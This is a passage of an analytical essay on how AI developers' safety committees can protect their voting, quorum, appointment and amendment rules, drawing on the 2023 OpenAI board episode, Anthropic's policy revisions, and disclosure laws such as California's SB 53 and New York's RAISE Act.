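Protecting a rule does little good if someone can replace the people who apply it. OpenAI's nonprofit board had six directors in November 2023. On November 17, four of them (Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner) removed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Greg Brockman, the sixth director, as chair. Four is a majority of six, so they had enough votes, and there was no dispute over the quorum.

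More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever signed it too. Within five days, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

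OpenAI's directors gave up their seats under pressure after dismissing the chief executive. Nobody had to change the rule that let a majority of them dismiss him, so a stronger amendment clause would have made no difference. The case is imperfect evidence about safety committees, because the board was deciding who should run the company and never publicly tied the dismissal to the safety of a particular model. But it shows that directors with an undisputed legal power can lose their positions within days of using it. It is also a reason for caution about Anthropic's Class E shares. Employees can be a check on founders, but OpenAI's employees sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive.

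Appointments can achieve the same result more quietly. Suppose three of the seven committee members support a release and the charter requires five votes. An executive who controls appointments can replace two opponents and win 5–2. A threshold of six would require three replacements, and unanimity would require four, so raising the threshold only means the executive has to replace more people.

An executive can also get around a voting threshold by adding seats. If three of seven members support a proposal and the charter requires five votes regardless of committee size, adding two supporters produces a 5–4 approval. If the charter instead requires five sevenths of the members, the executive must add seven supporters, which would double the committee's size and be hard to overlook. A charter should therefore protect the number of seats and the appointment rules as strongly as the voting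 threshold.

The safest arrangement is for the board or an outside body to appoint members for fixed, staggered terms and to remove them only for stated reasons, such as misconduct or long absence. According to The Standard, Anthropic plans similarly staggered terms for its directors after the founders' special share ends, with three groups serving three-year terms. If a seven-member safety committee had groups of two, two and three, replacing a majority of four would take at least two rounds of appointments. New members should not vote on a model that was already before the committee when they joined, unless their seat became vacant for an unrelated reason.

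### Supermajorities, delays, outside consent and expiry dates

The simplest protection is to require a supermajority for amendments. If members support harmful amendments as often as they wrongly approve unsafe models, raising the requirement from four of seven votes to six cuts the share of harmful amendments that pass from 12.6% to 0.4%. If each member supports an obviously sensible amendment with probability 0.95, it would still pass about 96% of the time with a six-vote requirement, but only 70% of the time if the vote had to be unanimous. Six of seven therefore looks like a good choice for the most important rules.

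As with votes on releases, this protection is weaker when committee members share the same judgements. If they all want a launch to go ahead, even requiring unanimity offers no protection.

A *waiting period* gives directors, staff or outsiders time to respond. Sixty days should be long enough for a board to meet, although a patient group can plan ahead. The charter can also prevent an amendment from applying to any model that the committee is already reviewing. That model would still need five votes, even if four members have amended the rule for the future. The exclusion should cover every model in training when someone proposes the amendment, so that a team can't withdraw a model and resubmit it under the new rule.

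*Outside consent* works best against a shared mistake or interest, because it brings in someone who isn't involved in the launch. The outside body's power depends heavily on the wording of the rule. A right to notice lets it object, a right to consultation lets it argue before the decision, and a consent requirement lets it refuse. The body also needs protection from removal by the people who want the change, and access to the evidence, because a trust that depends on management for all its information may approve whatever it receives.

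An *expiry date* can weaken or strengthen a committee, depending on what expires. If the five-vote rule lapses after two years, its opponents only have to prevent its renewal. Expiry dates are safer on exceptions and looser rules. For example, a developer might lower the threshold from five votes to four for one year, after which it returns to five unless the committee and the outside body renew the change.

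The most useful protection is probably a *one-way rule*, which makes a decision rule easy to tighten and hard to loosen. For example, four votes might be enough to tighten it immediately, while loosening it would require six votes, 60 days' notice and an outside body's consent. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making the safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap less ambitious merely because it can't achieve them. This is a mild version of a one-way rule, though it is an aspiration and not a voting rule.

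Someone has to decide whether a change tightens or loosens the rule, and the proposer's description won't be reliable. For voting rules, the committee can check this mechanically by using a spreadsheet to apply the old and new rules to every possible voting pattern. Each of the seven members can vote for, vote against or be absent, which gives 3^7, or 2,187, patterns. If the new rule would release a model in even one case where the old rule would block it, the committee should treat the change as loosening. The earlier change from "members" to "members present" counts as loosening because it lets three supporters win when only five members attend. A safety patch needs the reverse test, since blocking it may be the dangerous result.

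One-way rules can also let a bare majority impose restrictions that are hard to reverse. Four worried members could raise the approval threshold to seven, and two of them could then block every attempt to lower it. A stricter rule passed by a bare majority should therefore lapse after perhaps 90 days unless five members confirm it.

### Does entrenchment preserve mistakes?

The best objection to entrenchment is that AI changes quickly and nobody yet knows how to write good safety rules. Anthropic's revisions to its own rules support this objection. Anthropic dropped advance board approval of its evaluations because its most accurate tests changed too often. It found that testing every three months led teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones. It later decided that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were "overly rigid". It revised its threshold for automated AI research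 in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold has been difficult to define.

Anthropic put five versions of the policy into effect in 2026, 27 to 43 days apart. With a 60-day waiting period for every amendment, it would have had to propose each new version before the previous one took effect. A strict amendment rule written in 2023 might also have locked in the three-month deadline that Anthropic missed and later replaced.

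Much of this objection disappears if the developer entrenches its decision rules and leaves its technical standards flexible. Tests and lists of safeguards go out of date quickly, but a new kind of model doesn't usually change how many people should have to approve its release. Of the five versions in 2026, version 3.0 clearly weakened the directors' position by removing their advance notice of deployment decisions. Version 3.2 strengthened the trust's role in outside reviews. A waiting period only for loosening decision rules would not have delayed that change or most of the technical ones.

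The division isn't clean, because technical definitions often determine who reviews a model. In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that it won't treat the automated research threshold as crossed merely because AI has made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been; the overall pace must also be expected to accelerate. That may well be the better definition, but the same threshold determines which models count as "highly capable" and therefore when an outside review is required. A developer can manage this by adopting a new definition immediately for its research while using the old one for another 60 days to decide which models need review. Some models would get an unnecessary review, but that is a minor drawback.

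Strict amendment rules could also encourage evasion. If executives can't change a rule they dislike, they may reinterpret it, make exceptions, or write the next one too vaguely to constrain them. A company may also make fewer promises if it expects to be stuck with them. These risks are a good reason to entrench only the voting threshold, the quorum, the default outcome, the rules on appointments, scope and overrides, and the amendment clause. A developer could also test a new rule for a year before protecting it, as long as everyone knows it is provisional.

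Even rules on that short list will sometimes need quick correction. For example, if a charter requires an outsider at every valid meeting, the committee can't act once its only outsider resigns. The charter can allow an immediate repair if six members and the outside body agree, and make the repair expire after 90 days unless they adopt it through the normal procedure. Until they agree, the committee should still be able to restrict a model, so that a mistake in the rules delays releases but doesn't prevent a response to danger.

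## Publishing changes and checking that the rules were followed

An amendment rule determines who has to agree to a change, but it doesn't ensure that anyone else hears about it or that the committee follows the new rule. Suppose a team head proposes lowering the seven-member committee's approval threshold from five votes to four. A careful procedure for this amendment would have seven steps and take about 60 days.

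### Seven steps for an amendment

The proposer starts with a marked draft that shows the old wording next to the new. The draft has to cover every document the rule depends on, including definitions and appendices. It shows an added word such as "present", but not a new interpretation of unchanged words. It is also little help with a complete rewrite, because nearly every line is marked. In that case the proposer should list each old rule and state whether the new text keeps, changes or drops it. Such a list for version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy would have shown in one line that the directors were losing their advance notice of deployments.

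The proposer then writes down the reasons for the change, the best argument against it, and the name of every model under review or in training. Naming the models makes it harder to hide that the change was timed for a launch. The stated reasons may still be wrong, or may not be the real ones.

On day 1 the secretary gives *notice* to all seven members, the directors and the company's employees. Employees may see consequences that members miss, such as a test no longer being required. Silence is weak evidence of agreement, since people may not have read the draft or may not want to criticise an executive's proposal.

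On day 30 the committee votes under its amendment rule, and the secretary records each member's vote by name. The vote blocks a change that too few members support, but it is no safeguard when all the members want the same launch.

The company then *publishes* the new rule immediately. The rule takes effect no earlier than day 60, so outsiders have a month to object while the old rule still applies. The company doesn't have to act on their objections, but outsiders can spot problems it missed. Anthropic reports that after it released version 3.0 of its policy, readers pointed out two unclear passages, which it clarified in version 3.1 about five weeks later. If it had published a draft, it could have fixed both before the policy took effect.

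The secretary archives the old version of the rules, with the dates it was in force, and gives a copy to someone outside the company. Without that copy, the company could replace an old file and outsiders might be unable to prove it. An archive doesn't help with unwritten habits, which can disappear without any record.

Six months after the threshold changes, someone other than the proposer reviews the change by applying the old threshold to every vote since. If the committee has approved two models by 4–3, the reviewer can point out that the old rule would have blocked both releases and ask how the models have behaved. The review comes too late to stop either release, but it may provide evidence for restoring the old rule.

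### Sorting six changes

The charter needs a test for which changes are material, because sixty days is too long to wait to correct a job title. A workable test is to treat a change as minor only if it could not affect any vote, deadline, appointment or right to information.

In this example, the committee's charter sets a quorum of five and requires votes from five of the seven seats to approve a release. A majority of those present decides everything else, including whether to delegate the committee's power.

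| Proposed change | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The quorum falls from five to four | Material | Three members could delegate the committee's power with only one other member present, instead of two |
| A release needs six votes instead of five | Material | Two opponents could block a release, which now takes three |
| The voting rule moves, word for word, to the staff handbook | Material | Management could later change it alone |
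| Members get the evidence two days before a meeting instead of five | Material | A part-time outsider may not have time to read it |
| The regular meeting moves from Tuesday to Thursday | Minor | Every member can attend on either day |
| "Head of Security" becomes "Chief Security Officer" | Minor | The person, the duties and the manager stay the same |

If the committee lowers its quorum, the secretary should check the effect on every kind of decision the committee makes, not only releases. Lowering the quorum to four doesn't make releases easier to pass, because a release needs five votes. But for decisions made by a majority of those present, 175 of the 2,187 possible voting patterns would pass that previously failed for lack of a quorum.

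Raising the threshold to six is a material change even though it makes the rule stricter. With the illustrative error rates used earlier, the committee would block 42.3% of safe models instead of 14.8%, and staff should know that before they plan a launch. The 60-day delay doesn't apply, because it covers only changes that loosen the rules.

Either minor change could be material if the facts were slightly different, for example if the outsider taught on Thursdays or the new Chief Security Officer reported to the head of product. The secretary should therefore send minor changes to every member too, and treat a change as material if any member asks within a week.

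### What the law treats as material

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires AI developers with very large models and annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "material modification".

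If the committee's quorum is in the framework, changing it is probably material, because it affects who can approve a dangerous model. If it is only in a private charter, the developer can argue that it hasn't modified its framework. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" internal governance, which it can do without giving any numbers.

SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk. A committee's charter looks like an organisational protocol, so it arguably counts as part of the framework. A court might accept that reading, but an assessor shouldn't rely on it.

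The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework. If the framework promises that a majority of the committee approves every release, and the company privately lets two members approve releases, its claim to comply would be misleading. A vaguer promise that "experts review every release" would remain true whatever the quorum. Only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty.

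It also matters which document a company uses as its legal framework. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic says it addresses SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance frameworks, so the 30-day duty may not cover changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework could test whether the duty extends beyond the legal framework. If the rewrite changes Appendix B, OpenAI might argue that its legal framework has not changed, even though that framework refers readers to the appendix.

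New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Polk, it also requires large developers to republish their frameworks, with a justification, after "material" changes. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, written when the final amendment was still a proposal, gives the same 30-day deadline as California. An unpublished quorum would therefore probably fall outside this law too. However, Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that a new state office will be able to make rules, which could perhaps list quorums and voting thresholds as material. Penalties for repeated violations are also higher than in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for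 later ones.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use its safety and security chapter to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must record every framework update, material or not, in a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. They must also give the EU's AI Office access to the unredacted text within five business days of final internal approval.

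The code requires the framework to describe how the company approves changes to the framework. A new voting threshold for those changes would therefore probably belong in the changelog. A new threshold for releases might not, because the framework needs only a "high-level description" of the company's risk processes, and the number could stay in a private charter.

The Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* says that signatories must keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk management and provide them to the AI Office on request. Signatories have to publish only a summary of the framework, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

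Illinois's SB 315 takes a different approach and provides for audits from 2028. An auditor who could read the private charter and its earlier versions could discover a change to the quorum, whether or not the change was legally material.

A developer could remove most of this uncertainty by putting its quorum and voting threshold in the framework it publishes to comply with the law.

### Notice before and after a change

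Anthropic promises to publish every new version of its policy, with a change log, on or before the day it takes effect. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the company's Frontier Governance Framework, and OpenAI presents material ones to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight". It then publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the directors see an update before it takes effect.

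Suppose a company lowers its approval threshold from five votes to four on Monday, March 1, 2027, and releases a model on March 9 after a 4–3 vote. The table shows the latest date others would learn of the change under each publication rule, assuming the change is material and the rule covers the document containing the threshold.

| Publication rule | Latest notice | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| The 60-day procedure above | Late January | More than five weeks before the launch |
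| Anthropic's policy | March 1 | Eight days before the launch |
| EU code of practice | March 8, to the AI Office | One day before the launch |
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and OpenAI's governance framework | March 31 | 22 days after the launch |

Late notice of a rule change can embarrass the company, help an auditor and discourage similar changes. But it doesn't give directors a chance to stop the release or employees a chance to object beforehand.

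Anthropic's rule is much better than a 30-day delay, but publishing a change on the day it takes effect gives outsiders no time to respond beforehand. The eight-day gap in the example matches the gap between Anthropic's May 2025 security footnote and the launch of Claude Opus 4. With a 30-day deadline, Anthropic could have published the footnote three weeks after the launch instead of eight days before it.

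A 30-day deadline is also too long for policies that change often. Anthropic's versions 3.2 and 3.3 took effect 27 days apart, so it could have replaced version 3.2 before publishing that version. A company could even lower a threshold, use it once and restore the original before the deadline. SB 53 appears to require publication even then, but a company that posted only its current text would leave no public trace of the change. A charter should therefore require the company to publish every version that takes effect, however briefly.

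### Records that a stranger can recount

Publication tells people what the rule is, but checking that the committee followed it takes a record of each decision. Minutes should list the evidence members received, their objections and their reasons. A separate vote register should hold the facts needed to recalculate the result:

- the version of the model and the version of the charter in force
- the members then serving, and those present at the moment of the vote
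- anyone who stepped aside because of a conflict of interest
- each member's vote, and any later override

If the register shows a release after a 4–1 vote and the charter required five yes votes, an auditor can see the breach without knowing anything about AI. The secretary should send each entry to the members within two days, while they still remember how they voted. The EU code is looser, since signatories needn't keep their records of key decisions in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks. This saves work, but a record compiled a year later, after something has gone wrong, is much easier to tidy up.

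The committee also needs a register of waivers, which are permissions not to follow a rule. Each entry should give the rule, the reason, the expiry date, and the people who requested and granted the waiver. Three waivers in four months of the rule requiring the outsider to attend would suggest that the company needs a second outsider or no longer wants the current one to attend.

An auditor should also check that every release in the staff's log matches an approval, a waiver or a recorded override. An oral exemption of the kind Mira Murati described in her testimony would show up as a release with no matching record.

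An auditor who checks only a small sample of decisions can easily miss a breach. Suppose the committee made 40 decisions in a year and lacked a quorum for four of them. An auditor who checked five at random would have a 57% chance of missing all four, and one who checked ten would have a 30% chance. Checking attendance takes about a minute per decision, so the auditor should check all 40 and use samples only for the slower work of judging whether the evidence supported the decision.

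### Reports from employees

Staff sometimes know about a breach that does not appear in the records. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. Developers do not have to share a report with an officer or director who is accused of wrongdoing in it.

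The process is only for "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who noticed that nobody had voted might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law may protect them. The employee's report also has to concern a serious danger or a violation of SB 53. Breaking a quorum rule would count as a violation if the rule was in the published framework, because SB 53 requires the developer to comply with its framework. If the rule was only in a private charter, the employee would probably have to argue that the breach itself was dangerous.

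Anthropic lets any of its staff report possible noncompliance with its scaling policy, anonymously if they wish. They can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The policy has no such requirement for complaints about the chief executive. The board gets quarterly updates that include reports the company couldn't substantiate.

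In February 2026 Anthropic also gave staff a way to ask informally about possible violations. This suits an employee who thinks a vote looked odd but isn't ready to accuse anyone. But employees can't report a broken rule if they don't know the rule, so every employee should be able to read the charter.

### Auditors and the White House accord

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party review of whether it followed the main procedural commitments in its scaling policy. A reviewer could check, for example, whether both officers approved each Risk Report and shared it promptly with the board and the trust.

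The Long-Term Benefit Trust can approve outside reviewers of Risk Reports, but not the procedural reviewer. Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the procedural reviewer's findings, and the word "main" leaves it some choice about what to include. The reviewer has no published quorum or voting threshold against which to check the board's and the trust's votes.

Many developers have promised even less. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve developers they studied a score of zero for involving internal auditors. The EU code encourages a more formal structure. A signatory can show that it has allocated responsibility properly by, among other things, assigning oversight to a specific board committee or independent body and assurance to someone such as a head of internal audit.

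In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on similar safeguards. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding". A company that dismissed its auditor would break a public promise, but the accord alone would give nobody grounds to sue.

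The auditor could still be useful if given access to the private charter, the vote register and the waivers. An assessor should ask who can dismiss the auditor and whether the auditor may report directly to the board committee. That committee needs its own quorum and voting rules. A company could also give its promise more legal force by repeating it in its SB 53 framework.

### Outside groups that track edits

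Several groups outside the companies compare safety policies. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers published the score, supporting quotations and reasoning for all 780 combinations of framework and criterion, so a later reader can apply the same criteria to a new version and see where it became weaker. AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also score developers' practices.

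Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. They also explain that without change logs, outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible adaptation from a weaker promise. But given the earlier omissions from OpenAI's and Anthropic's logs, readers have to compare the texts as well.

Broad company scores can miss small edits to decision rules, such as adding the word "present" to a voting rule, and no outside group can score a charter it has never seen. A simpler method would be better at catching small edits. A volunteer could save every policy on the day it appears, compare it with the previous version using ordinary software, and check who decides, who can override them, who appoints them and what directors receive. That might take an afternoon per version. Volunteers can lose interest, so it would be better for a foundation or university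 to pay someone to do this.

### Secrecy, security and box-ticking

Companies have good reasons to keep some committee records private. Minutes may describe a test whose details would help someone build a weapon, and members may speak less freely if they expect a hostile lawyer to read every remark. The company can record votes and reasons without keeping a transcript, give the full minutes to the directors and the auditor, and publish a summary.

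SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It is hard to see how any of these reasons would cover a decision rule such as "five votes out of seven". A developer that redacts something generally has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the original for five years. There is a better case for withholding members' names, since publishing them could expose employees to threats, and it is usually enough to publish their job titles.

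Another objection is that if a published charter shows that one person can lift a restriction on a model, attackers will know whom to impersonate or bribe. Requiring a second person to confirm the decision is safer than keeping the charter secret, because many employees would know who can lift the restriction anyway.

Anthropic used to share its fully unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July 2026 it has instead promised to share them with at least 200 employees, because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. This is a reasonable compromise for details of dangerous capabilities, but it would be a poor one for voting rules, because employees who hadn't seen the rules couldn't recognise a breach.

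The most serious objection is that following the rules can become box-ticking. A committee can meet with a full quorum, vote 5–2, file perfect minutes and still release a dangerous model because nobody read the evidence carefully. Anthropic's annual procedural review might find nothing wrong in such a case, because it deliberately excludes substantive outcomes. Penalties can make the problem worse, since a developer that faces a fine for breaking its own framework has a reason to write rules too vague to break.

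An auditor can partly correct for this by choosing a few decisions and interviewing the people who voted no. The auditor should ask what further evidence they wanted, whether they got it, and whether anyone answered their objections before the launch. If nobody ever votes no and every meeting lasts ten minutes, the auditor should tell the board, even if the committee is following every rule in its charter.
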